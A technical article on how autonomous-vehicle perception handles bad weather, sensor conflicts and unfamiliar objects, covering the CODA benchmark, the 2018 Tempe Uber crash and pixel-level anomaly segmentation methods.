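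The conflict is harder to resolve when one sensor detects an obstacle and the other doesn't. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of obstacles, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses only 1%, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms but raises the share of missed obstacles to 19%. In practice the errors are not independent, since heavy rain affects cameras, LiDAR and to some extent radar at once, so a car that brakes for either sensor would miss more than 1%.

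Bijelic and colleagues tested a more flexible rule in 2020 on recordings from northern Europe. Their network combined cameras, LiDAR and radar, and gave more weight to a sensor wherever its data contained more information. Although they trained it only on clear weather, it detected vehicles in real fog and snow better than single-sensor networks did. However, a fusion network that always had clean LiDAR data in training may rely on it so heavily that the cameras can't compensate when the LiDAR fails. Developers can counter this by randomly removing one sensor's data during training.

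### The camera-only dispute

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long defended the company's camera-only design by arguing that roads suit drivers who use eyes and a brain, so cameras and a good enough neural network should suffice. In August 2025 he also argued that radar and LiDAR reduce safety, because when sensors conflict, the car has to choose which one to rely on. Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's AI work, has argued that every extra sensor costs money, needs calibration and maintenance, and takes engineers' time away from the cameras.

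Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, argues instead that cameras, LiDAR and radar have different weaknesses, so with overlapping coverage one type of sensor can compensate for another in darkness or bad weather. The sixth generation of its system has 13 cameras, 4 LiDARs and 6 radars.

Some measurements favour Tesla's argument. The night score on ACDC rose from 24.3% with RobustNet to 57.9% with SIFR with no change to the cameras, so poor results from older networks are weak evidence of what cameras can achieve. LiDAR also has domain shifts. In tests by Sanchez and colleagues, one model scored half as high on one LiDAR as on another recording the same streets. A developer who adds a sensor has to collect data and test for that sensor too.

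The claim that sensor conflicts make a car less safe has weaker support. The example with two sensors shows that extra information can increase false alarms, but the developer can choose how to balance these against missed obstacles. Waymo began offering motorway rides to the public in November 2025, in cars with all three kinds of sensor, although Musk had also cited sensor conflicts as the reason its cars couldn't use motorways.

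Darkness remains the main difficulty for cameras. SIFR scores almost 26 points lower at night than in fog, and even with real night images in training, REIN stayed almost 17 points below its clear-weather score. The nine crashes in NHTSA's Tesla investigation involved a system without radar or LiDAR operating in glare, fog or dust. They show that the risk is real, but they don't show how many another sensor would have prevented.

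Waymo has published crash rates well below those of human drivers in the same cities. Its cars also use detailed maps, restricted operating areas and remote assistance, so these rates don't isolate the benefit of LiDAR or radar. A better test would be to run the same driving system on the same roads with and without the additional sensors, but neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

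## What a perception model does with an object it was never taught

Training on night images and adding a radar help a vehicle recognise familiar objects in bad conditions, but neither adds a new class to the model. Even in clear daylight, a segmentation model with no class for a lorry tyre in the lane has to label it as something else, and an object detector without that class may misname the tyre or miss it.

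### A known class for every pixel

Softmax converts the raw score sₖ of each class into a share of the total:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a pixel of ordinary asphalt has raw scores of 10 for road, 6 for car and 5 for vegetation, and much lower scores for the other classes. Softmax gives road 97.6%. The tyre resembles none of the classes closely, so its scores might be 5, 1 and 0, but softmax still gives road 97.6%. The drop of 5 in all three scores was the only sign that the input gave little evidence for any class, and the division in softmax cancels it. Some anomaly scores use the raw values for this reason.

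The surroundings also make the model more likely to label a small object "road". The model computes each pixel's features from a wide area of the image, and around a distant tyre that area is nearly all asphalt. A sofa is large enough to show its own edges and texture, so the model may label different parts of it as car, wall and road. The road label is the dangerous one, because a planner normally treats road as free space.

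### Missed and misnamed objects

A detector's label for regions that fit none of its classes is "background", which means that nothing of interest is there. During training, the detector compares many candidate regions with the boxes annotators drew. A region that strongly overlaps a box takes that box's class, and a region that overlaps none serves as an example of background. If a dog stands in a training image and the annotators had no class for dogs, the region around the dog also becomes an example of background.

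The loss for such a region is −log p, where p is the probability the detector gives to background. At a probability of 0.2 the loss is 1.61, and raising the probability to 0.9 reduces it to 0.11. Training therefore teaches the detector to ignore the dog. This is worse than how void pixels are treated in Cityscapes, where Cordts and colleagues left them out of the gradient. Detectors without a separate background output can learn to push all class scores towards zero in such regions, which has the same effect.

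A detector can still draw a box around an unknown object that shares enough features with a known class. A pushchair has wheels and stands about as high as a child, so "cyclist" or "pedestrian" may score higher than background. *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a paper on three-dimensional detection, describes conventional detectors as either ignoring unfamiliar objects or misclassifying them with too much confidence. The confidence threshold can turn a misclassified object into a missed one. If the pushchair gets a cyclist box with a confidence of 0.4 and the system discards everything below 0.5, the pushchair goes unreported. A lower threshold would keep that box, along with more boxes around shadows and reflections.

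LiDAR detectors have the same limitation. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) points out that well-known networks such as VoxelNet and PointRCNN can detect only the classes in their training set. Laser pulses still bounce off the tyre, so its points remain in the data even when the detector draws no box around them. Methods that detect obstacles without classifying them use these points.

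### From a wrong label to the brakes

After detection, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames and estimates how each object is moving. A prediction module then estimates where each object will go, and the planner chooses a path and a speed. If the detector misses the tyre, these later steps receive no box for it, and the car drives on unless another sensor or program detects it.

Misclassifying an unknown object is often less harmful than missing it. A sofa classified as a car is still detected as an obstacle in the lane, and a planner that stops for a stationary car will stop for the sofa. The class matters more when the prediction module uses it to predict behaviour. The module may predict that the "car" will move off with the traffic, so the vehicle brakes late. A wrong class can also make the vehicle brake needlessly, as when the detector classifies a plastic bag as a pedestrian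 and the vehicle brakes hard with a lorry behind it.

Names that change from frame to frame cause a further problem. The tracker needs at least two positions to compute a velocity:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

If a perception system starts a new record whenever its classification of an object changes, it has only one position for the object after each change and can't calculate a velocity. An object crossing the road then repeatedly looks stationary. This happened in the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

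### How many unusual objects detectors find

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the first large test of detectors on unusual objects in real traffic. The researchers selected 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets that total more than a million scenes, and labeled 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Each object had to block, or be about to block, a possible path of the vehicle. It also had to belong to a class that driving datasets usually lack, or be an unusual example of a common class. More than 90% of the objects belong to the classes usually lacking.

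The measure was average recall, the share of marked objects that a predicted box matches, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Li and colleagues preferred it to average precision because they had marked only the unusual objects, so a precision score would penalise a detector for correctly finding an ordinary car. These four detectors show the range of results:

| Detector | Training data | Its own test data | CODA, all marked objects | CODA, common classes | CODA, novel classes |
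|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 9.7% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% | 7.6% |
| Deformable DETR | SODA10M | 49.4% | 7.2% | 34.6% | Not measured |
| ORE | SODA10M | 59.7% | 8.3% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

The best result for all marked objects was 12.8%. This score ignores names, so a traffic cone in a box marked "car" counts as found, and misnaming doesn't explain the low result. Strict requirements for box accuracy explain only part of it, because the same RetinaNet still found only 23.2% of the objects at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

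The detector misses many of these objects before it classifies anything. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind and then classifies them. Li and colleagues scored the proposals alone, about 1,000 per image, for a version trained on SODA10M, a large Chinese driving dataset. Average recall was 8.1%, compared with 11.9% for a RetinaNet that produced about 86 boxes per image. The proposal stage learns from the same labelled boxes as the rest of the detector, so it also learns to treat unlabelled objects as background.

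ORE is an open-world detector, which can label an object "unknown". It detected only 3.4% of the novel objects, though ordinary detectors with the same training data had no output that could count as detecting those classes. The detectors trained on BDD100K did best on novel classes, probably because that dataset has more classes than the other two, including traffic signs. Some of the objects counted as "novel" were therefore not new to them.

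CODA is harder than a random sample of unusual objects because of how Li and colleagues chose its objects. For most of the scenes, they grouped LiDAR points into clusters and projected them onto the camera image as candidate boxes. They then discarded candidates that overlapped strongly with anything a good detector had classified as a common object. This removed many objects that detectors find but mislabel, and left the ones they miss. RetinaNet's recall was 10.2% on the scenes selected this way, compared with 12.8% on CODA as a whole.

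Another filter may have had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues used a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes to discard candidates that it labelled mostly as road, pavement, buildings or other background. If the model labelled a tyre as road, the filter removed the tyre. Annotators later added missed objects, but only in scenes the procedure had already selected. CODA may therefore contain too few of the objects that a segmentation model mislabels as road.

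Most of the marked objects are ordinary road equipment, such as traffic cones and barriers, and a developer can add classes for those. The 2022 results show how a detector handles objects outside its class list, but a current detector with a longer list would probably find more of the cones.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

Later work with CODA moved from drawing boxes to describing scenes. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes CODA-LM, a 2024 benchmark in which vision-language models describe a whole scene, describe an object at a given position and suggest how to drive. Its developers trained their own model, which matched GPT-4V, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Describing an object at a known position is easier than finding it, so a good description doesn't show that the model would have noticed the object by itself.

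*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven planners, which turn sensor data into a path for the car. The researchers used an image-editing model to insert hazards, such as a vehicle blocking the lane or a collapsed road surface, into real street images from the nuScenes dataset. Each planner processed every scene with and without the hazard. The benchmark has 3,181 pairs of scenes. People checked 168 of the edits by hand and found 163 acceptable.

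The planned path entered the hazard area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. The planners reacted to the edits, but they shifted the path mainly along the road and very little to the side. ST-P3, a planner from 2022, had the lowest rate at 78.1%. Impromptu VLA, a much newer system built on a vision-language model, was at 78.9%, so broader pretraining had not solved the problem in this test.

These figures don't measure how often perception misses unknown objects. Many of the hazards are familiar, such as pedestrians and traffic lights, and some of the forbidden areas are parts of a junction where another vehicle has right of way. Impromptu VLA's score for keeping a safe distance varied only from 17.9% to 20.3% across six groups of hazards. If unfamiliar objects were the main cause of these scores, the model should have scored clearly higher on the groups with familiar hazards.

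A planner can also detect a hazard correctly and still choose a bad path. The car's speed and all other non-visual inputs were the same in both versions of a scene, so a planner that relies heavily on them would change its path little whatever the cameras showed. Luo and colleagues scored planned paths without driving them, so a car might have corrected its course a moment later. The results show that current planners often fail to avoid hazards in edited images, but they don't show which part of the system fails.

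### Electric scooters and delivery robots

A tyre on the road is rare, but a new kind of road user can become common within a few years after a dataset is recorded. Where a dataset was recorded matters as much as when. Tricycles are among the common classes in SODA10M because they are ordinary traffic in Chinese cities, but a detector trained on BDD100K has no class for them.

Electric scooters are difficult because their riders look like pedestrians and move like cyclists. Abrecht and colleagues expect a detector with no scooter class to classify the rider as a pedestrian. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h covers less than 3 metres in two seconds, while a scooter at 20 km/h covers 11 metres. A tracker that measures the rider's speed can correct for the wrong class, unless the prediction module limits pedestrians to lower speeds. When a rider first appears from behind a parked van, the tracker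 has not yet measured a speed, so the module has to estimate it from the class.

Gilroy and colleagues built a test set of partly hidden scooter riders in 2022. Their detector, which they designed for hidden objects, performed about 16% better than the best earlier method. They had trained it to recognize scooter riders, so the result shows the benefit of a better method, not how much worse a detector performs when that class is left out of training. CODA doesn't show that difference for scooter riders either, because it combines all novel classes into one score.

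Delivery robots look like objects but move like road users. In December 2024, a turning Waymo robotaxi hit a Serve Robotics delivery robot at low speed in Los Angeles. According to Waymo, its system had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object. That label is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a robot crossing the street from a stationary object such as a litter bin. One collision can't show how often detectors miss or misclassify these robots.

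### A new class or a rare form of a known one

A person in a dinosaur costume is still a pedestrian, a class on the model's list, so labeling them "background" or "animal" is an error that more varied training images of people might prevent. The usual lists have no correct class for a delivery robot, and training on more images of the listed classes would not add one. Developers have to add a class or use a method that detects objects without classifying them.

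CODA contains both objects from untaught classes and unusual members of taught ones, and its results suggest that detectors struggle with the second kind too. Deformable DETR had an average recall of 49.4% on its usual test data and 34.6% on CODA objects from the same classes. Part of this gap comes from different cities and cameras, and part from the selection of objects that another detector had missed. Still, training on a class clearly did not guarantee that the detector would find its unusual members.

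The existing class "vegetation" correctly describes a fallen tree across the road, so *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* treats the tree as an obstacle rather than a new category. The correct label doesn't help a planner designed for vegetation that stays beside the road.

A vehicle cannot easily tell these cases apart from the camera image alone. The costume may look less like the training data than the delivery robot does. For the next few seconds of driving, it is also more important to detect that something is there and where it is going than to tell the cases apart.

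### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by an experimental driving system from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A human operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the event from the car's data. The times and classifications below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

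| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (LiDAR) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
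| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors worked, with radar detecting the woman when the car was about 107 metres away and LiDAR detecting her 0.4 seconds later. The system had classes for pedestrians and for cyclists, so she was not an unknown object, but a person walking beside a bicycle is an uncommon combination of the two. The system failed to classify her as a pedestrian at any point and kept changing the class it assigned her.

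Uber's design made these errors much more serious. The LiDAR had followed her across the road for about four seconds, but whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. After every change to "vehicle" or "bicycle" except the last, which came 1.2 seconds before impact, it first predicted that she would stay where she was. Once the classification had lasted a little longer, it assumed that she would travel along the left lane, as traffic there normally does.

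Uber's system could label an unknown object "other", so it did not have to choose a known class. This helped little, because the system assigned no goal to anything with that label and treated it as stationary. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around the woman as if she were stationary, passing on the right, the side she was walking towards. The system detected an emergency only at 1.2 seconds before impact, when that path was no longer possible.

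A correct classification might not have been enough, because Uber's software didn't assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from their measured movement, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB report isn't entirely consistent here, as one passage gives the missing crosswalk as a reason for the misclassification itself. The situation was foreseeable, since Uber's test vehicles had travelled the route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing this way.

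Uber had deliberately programmed the next delay. When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second, without alerting the operator, to avoid sudden braking after false alarms. If braking within the system's limits still couldn't prevent a collision after that second, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake as hard as those limits allowed to reduce the force of the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at about 63 km/h.

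Those limits were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of change of 5 m/s³, so braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. Under these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was about 46 metres away and could still have stopped if the system had predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds, only about 22 metres remained. Braking then would have lowered the impact speed to roughly 56 km/h with the limit on the rate of change, or 28 km/h if full deceleration had been available at once. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have achieved little, because the earlier prediction errors had used up most of the time.

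Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for deciding between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. These results are optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

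The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. She looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. Contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak oversight of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

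After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed full braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and raised the limit on the rate of change of acceleration to 20 m/s³. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and braked in time to avoid her. That version differed in both perception and prediction, so the simulation can't show whether keeping the earlier positions would have been enough with the old, unstable classifications.

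## Scoring pixels and regions as unknown

Uber's software could label an object "other", but a segmentation model trained on Cityscapes has no such label. Developers can instead compute an anomaly score for every pixel from values the model already produces. A map of these scores can show where in the lane the sofa lies, whereas an image-level monitor gives only one score for the whole image.

### Scores from the class outputs

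Papers call the raw class scores sₖ "logits", and softmax turns them into the values pₖ. Zhao, Li and Guo (2025), in *From Pixel to Mask*, review the scores that need nothing else. Here are four of them, with signs chosen so that a higher value means a less familiar pixel:

- Maximum softmax probability: 1 − maxₖ pₖ
- Entropy: −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ
- Maximum logit: −maxₖ sₖ
- Energy: −T log Σₖ exp(sₖ/T)

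T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Suppose a model has three classes and gives one pixel the logits (6, 4, 1) and another (12, 10, 7). The gaps between the logits are the same, so softmax gives both pixels 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01.

| Anomaly score | Logits (6, 4, 1) | Logits (12, 10, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Entropy | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Maximum logit | −6 | −12 |
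| Energy | −6.13 | −12.13 |

Only the maximum logit and the energy distinguish the two pixels. Both indicate that the first is less familiar, because its logits are lower for every class.

Softmax can also make a familiar pixel look unfamiliar. A pixel on a van might get logits of 12 for car, 12 for truck and 7 for bus. Car and truck split most of the probability, so the maximum softmax score rises to 0.50, above the 0.12 of the pixel with weak evidence. The maximum logit is unaffected by this split.

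The advantage of logits varies between test sets. Shoeb and colleagues computed maximum logit and entropy scores on the same network, which had a DINOv2 encoder. On the cleaned LostAndFound set, the maximum logit had an average precision (AP) of 60.2% and entropy had 36.9%. On RoadObstacle21, both had 42.7%.

Typical logits also differ by class. If road pixels usually get a top logit of about 15 and bicycle pixels about 8, an ordinary bicycle scores as less familiar than a tyre that the model labels "road" with a logit of 10. Standardised maximum logit corrects this by subtracting the predicted class's mean top logit and dividing by that class's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2 for both classes, the bicycle scores 0 and the tyre −2.5, so the tyre now looks less familiar. The correction depends on statistics from the training images, which may not hold elsewhere. *Road-Aware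 Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) reports an AP of 36.6% for the standardised version on one set of LostAndFound images, compared with 18.8% for the plain maximum logit. But on 30 validation images of obstacles, the standardised version reached 18.6%, compared with 43.4% for maximum softmax.

Another method is to run several networks and measure how much they disagree. Shoeb and colleagues explain this with a standard decomposition, in which the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus the disagreement between them. If two networks both give 0.5 to car and 0.5 to truck, the total entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, so the pixel is merely ambiguous. If one network is certain of car and the other of truck, the total is still 0.69 but comes entirely from disagreement,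 which suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the class. This method has worked poorly on roads. The ensemble that Chan and colleagues tested on RoadObstacle21 had an AP of 1.1%, compared with 15.7% for a single network's maximum softmax. An ensemble also multiplies the computation by the number of networks.

### Boundaries, distant objects and unusual roads

*Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) is an early comparison of these scores for driving, and its example images show most of the errors that later papers still report. In one image, a network labelled two storage crates almost entirely as road, but the maximum softmax score marked both as unknown. In another, two networks labelled an Indian autorickshaw as a car, and its entropy was about the same as that of the real cars nearby. A flooded road also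 received the label "road" and a low anomaly score. All these scores measure the model's uncertainty, so they miss errors made with high confidence.

Boundaries cause the opposite error, in which familiar pixels score as unknown. A pixel on the line between a car and the road contains some of each, so the model may give each class a probability of 0.5. Its entropy is then 0.69, higher than the 0.40 in the example above. Angus and colleagues tried to remove these outlines with image filters that shrink and regrow the flagged areas, but their measures improved by only about 0.001. Shaded areas and the far end of the street also scored high.

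Distant objects are hard to detect because they cover few pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a brick 20 cm wide and 10 cm high covers 8 by 4 pixels at 50 metres. DINOv2 computes one feature vector for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels, so the brick fills about a sixth of a patch and the rest is asphalt. A high score on such a patch is hard to distinguish from the noisy scores at the far end of any street, and a filter that removes small regions also removes the brick.

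Unusual road surfaces mostly affect methods that learn what a familiar road looks like. Embedding density fits a normalising flow to a segmentation network's inner features and flags improbable ones. Its average precision was 61.7% on the cleaned LostAndFound set, whose streets resemble those in Cityscapes, but 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, which has more varied surfaces and lighting. At one setting, Chan and colleagues counted 10,972 false regions in the 327 images of RoadObstacle21, or about 34 per image.

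### What the test sets contain

The main benchmarks all define "unknown" relative to the 19 Cityscapes classes, but they contain very different images.

| Test set | Test images | Unknown objects | Scenes and scored area |
|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound, cleaned | 1,043 | 1,709, of 7 types | 12 street scenes in Germany, road only |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Lost cargo and similar obstacles | A selection from LostAndFound with new labels, roadside included |
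| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Animals and household items | Objects pasted into Cityscapes images |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track (RoadAnomaly21) | 100 | 262, of 26 types | Web photographs from around the world, whole street |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track (RoadObstacle21) | 327 | 388, of 31 types | Roads in Switzerland and Germany, road only |

LostAndFound has many images, but most are frames from the same few videos, so they vary little. Every image in SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track shows a different scene. The track's predecessor, RoadAnomaly, has 60 web photographs and remains in use because its labels are public. Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan keep their test labels private so that developers can't tune methods to them. Both publish small validation sets instead, and the two from SegmentMeIfYouCan have 10 and 30 images.

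In the obstacle track, anything on the road that a car can't drive over counts as an obstacle, whether or not Cityscapes has a class for it. Chan and colleagues chose this rule partly because the border between known and unknown classes is blurred, but they picked obstacles that would also qualify as unknown, such as sleighs. Shoeb and colleagues object that scoring only the road makes the task much easier, since the method just has to separate road from everything else. In a vehicle, another network has to supply the outline of the road, and if that outline leaves out a sofa on the road, the sofa doesn't get scored.

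### Counting pixels and counting objects

Pixel measures give more weight to large objects, as in the earlier example of the sofa and the brick. In the anomaly track, the largest unknown object counts as much as 80 of the smallest.

The region measures by Chan and colleagues give each object equal weight instead. For a true object k, let P be all the predicted regions that touch it, and A the pixels of other true objects. The adjusted intersection over union is

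sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Removing A means that a single predicted region may cover two neighbouring objects without a penalty. For each predicted region, a second number called PPV gives the share of its pixels that lie on true objects. An object counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ, and a predicted region counts as a false alarm if its PPV is at or below τ. With TP objects found, FN missed and FP false alarms,

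F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

The benchmark averages F1 over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75, and each object counts equally regardless of its size. Suppose a brick covers 100 pixels, and the only predicted region contains 80 of them plus 60 pixels of road. The sIoU is 80/160 = 0.5, so the brick counts as found at the five thresholds below 0.5 and missed at the other six. The average F1 is 5/11, or 45%.

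The difference is large in practice. Maximized Entropy, the best of the first methods on the anomaly track, had an AP of 85.5%, but at the most lenient threshold it found 177 of the 262 objects and produced 413 false regions. Even the object scores are somewhat generous, because the benchmark discards predicted regions below 500 pixels in the anomaly track and 50 in the obstacle track. Shoeb and colleagues criticise this because segmentation should be good at finding small debris, and because the filter also hides scattered false alarms.

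Separating neighbouring objects is even harder. *OoDIS* found that methods outlining each unknown object individually performed only moderately well. Bounding-box detectors, including open-vocabulary ones, were clearly deficient in difficult conditions.

### Training with pasted objects

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced for whole images, gives the model examples of things outside its class list. For street scenes it usually works like this:

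1. Developers train a segmentation model on Cityscapes as usual.
2. They take objects with drawn outlines from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, or from a similar dataset, leaving out classes that Cityscapes already has.
3. They paste these objects into street images and mark their pixels as outliers.
4. They continue training for a while. Ordinary pixels keep their usual loss, and outlier pixels get a loss that rewards doubt.
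5. In the vehicle, pixels with high doubt are treated as unknown.

In Maximized Entropy, the loss for an outlier pixel is −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ, where K is the number of classes and pₖ is the softmax value for class k. The loss is lowest when all K values are equal. With 19 classes, the loss for a pixel of a pasted dog is 5.58 if the model gives "road" a value of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly among the other classes. It falls to 2.94 if the model gives every class 1/19. Other methods reduce the logits on outlier pixels or train an extra output for "unknown".

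The extra training makes the model worse at its original task. In experiments by Shoeb and colleagues, Maximized Entropy lowered mIoU on the Cityscapes classes by 1.6 points, and RbA lowered it by 2.5. They consider this highly undesirable, since familiar objects are far more common on the road than unknown ones. UEM, a method from 2025, avoids this drop by leaving the segmentation model unchanged and training a separate module. It scores a pixel by comparing how probable the pixel's features are among the pasted objects with how probable they are among familiar ones.

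### Scoring masks

Mask2Former, a segmentation network from 2022, does not classify each pixel separately. It produces about a hundred masks, each with a value mᵢ between 0 and 1 at every pixel and a set of class probabilities pᵢ(k) for the mask as a whole. One class probability is reserved for "no object". The network's score for class k at a pixel is

qₖ = Σᵢ pᵢ(k) · mᵢ

Unlike softmax values, these scores don't have to add up to one, so a pixel that no mask claims has low scores for all classes. RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this directly:

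RbA = −Σₖ tanh(qₖ)

The tanh function limits how much any one class can contribute. If the road mask has a value of 0.98 at an asphalt pixel and a road probability of 0.99, the pixel's q for road is 0.97 and its RbA score is about −0.75. At a pixel on the sofa, the road mask might have a value of 0.1, and another mask might have a value of 0.2 and a car probability of 0.5. Road and car then each have a q of about 0.1, and the RbA score is about −0.20, clearly higher than the asphalt pixel's.

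Mask2Anomaly computes 1 − maxₖ qₖ from the same quantities, which gives 0.03 for the asphalt and 0.90 for the sofa. It also trains with a loss that separates the masks of known classes from those of pasted objects. UNO adds a mask query that learns to find unknown objects, and combines that query's output with the "no object" output.

Masks follow the outlines of whole objects, so they produce fewer scattered pixels. But the approach depends on how this type of network splits up an image, so developers can't easily transfer it to a different design. RbA and UNO also use an image encoder with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb and colleagues regard as impractical for real-time use in a vehicle.

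### Comparing the image with a reconstruction

Lis and colleagues proposed image resynthesis in 2019 to detect objects that a segmentation model mislabels. The model labels a street image, and a generative network creates a new image from the labels alone. If the model labelled a sofa as "road", the new image shows asphalt where the sofa was. A third network then compares the new image with the original and marks where they differ.

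The comparison is difficult because the painted image differs from the real one in many harmless ways. A label map doesn't contain the colour of a car, so a red car may be painted blue. The comparing network has to learn which differences matter. The method also depends on a wrong label producing a visible difference. If the segmentation model labels a boulder "car", the painted car will look different from the boulder, but if it labels a carpet "road", the difference may be slight.

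Road inpainting erases a patch of road from the image and fills it in from the surroundings. Plain asphalt looks much the same afterwards, but a tyre disappears, so a large difference between the original and the filled-in patch marks an obstacle. On RoadObstacle21, inpainting had an AP of 52.6%, compared with 37.2% for resynthesis.

Later versions, such as JSRNet, learned only the appearance of the road. JSRNet had an AP of 74.2% on the cleaned LostAndFound set but 28.1% on RoadObstacle21, so it is still weak on unusual surfaces. Its successor, DaCUP, models several kinds of road and uses inpainting to discard false alarms. It reached 81.4% and 81.5% on the same two sets without training on pasted objects. All these methods are slow because labelling, painting and comparing have to run one after another. Shoeb and colleagues name this delay as the main disadvantage.

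### Adding language

Methods that look only at appearance often flag an odd cloud or an unusual tree, although sky and vegetation are both familiar classes. Models trained on images and text may recognise the cloud as sky anyway. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, built a method called VL-Anomaly on this idea. During training, it moves Mask2Former's features towards CLIP's text features for the 19 class names. On the road it combines three kinds of evidence:

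S = 1 − maxₖ (0.7·cₖ + 0.2·tₖ + 0.1·gₖ)

Here cₖ is the segmentation model's confidence in class k at the pixel, tₖ is the similarity between the pixel's features and the text for that class, and gₖ is the similarity between the whole image and that text. If the model's confidence that an odd cloud is sky is only 0.4, but both similarities are 0.9, the score is 0.45 instead of the 0.6 that confidence alone would give. For a given class, gₖ is the same at every pixel, so it can't locate an object.

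Compared with Mask2Anomaly, VL-Anomaly lowers the FPR95 on the anomaly track from 14.6% to 3.5% and raises AP from 88.7% to 95.1%. On the obstacle track, its AP is slightly lower, at 91.0% compared with 93.3%. This may be because the scored area contains no sky or vegetation, which leaves little to correct using text. VL-Anomaly still needs pasted COCO objects in training.

Yan and Elger's method needs no additional training and no outlier examples. It fills in the outline of the road mask from a trained Mask2Former and treats any holes in the original mask as possible obstacles. CLIP then compares each hole with descriptions of the 19 classes. If CLIP assigns one of the classes a confidence above 0.8, the hole gets an anomaly score of 0.05; otherwise it gets 0.99. A crate in the lane therefore gets a high score, while a car gets a low one because it is one of the 19 classes.

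On the 100 validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found, this raised the AP of Maskomaly, the training-free method it builds on, from 17.2% to 67.4%. Adding general descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" brought it to 75.0%. On the anomaly track's ten validation images, however, AP fell from 94.1% to 92.8%. The method relies on the twentieth query finding the road in this trained network, so developers would have to search for the right query again after retraining. An obstacle at the edge of the road may also leave a notch in the outline instead of a hole, which the filling step would miss.

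*OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of choosing one anomaly threshold for a whole image. A low threshold covers an entire sofa but also flags parts of the background, while a high one leaves only fragments of the sofa. OoDDINO uses Grounding DINO, a language-guided detector, to draw boxes around likely anomalies. Small networks then set one threshold inside the boxes and a stricter one outside. The method can be added to existing pixel scores, but it requires running a second large model on every frame, and an object without a box has to pass the stricter threshold.

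### Adding layout

A traffic cone is ordinary beside the road but a hazard in the lane. Pasted COCO objects teach a model little about this difference, because the model can detect them by their texture. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, therefore cut objects such as bins out of Cityscapes itself and placed them on the road. After people removed images in which the object floated or had the wrong perspective, more than 6,000 remained as a training set called Logic-6K.

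LARAD keeps a segmentation network with a DINOv2 encoder unchanged and adds one small branch. The branch computes the maximum softmax score for each part of the image and selects the parts that score above 0.1. A set of learned queries then gathers information only from those parts. Before that, a module exchanges information between neighbouring patches, so the features of a bin, for example, also reflect the asphalt around it.

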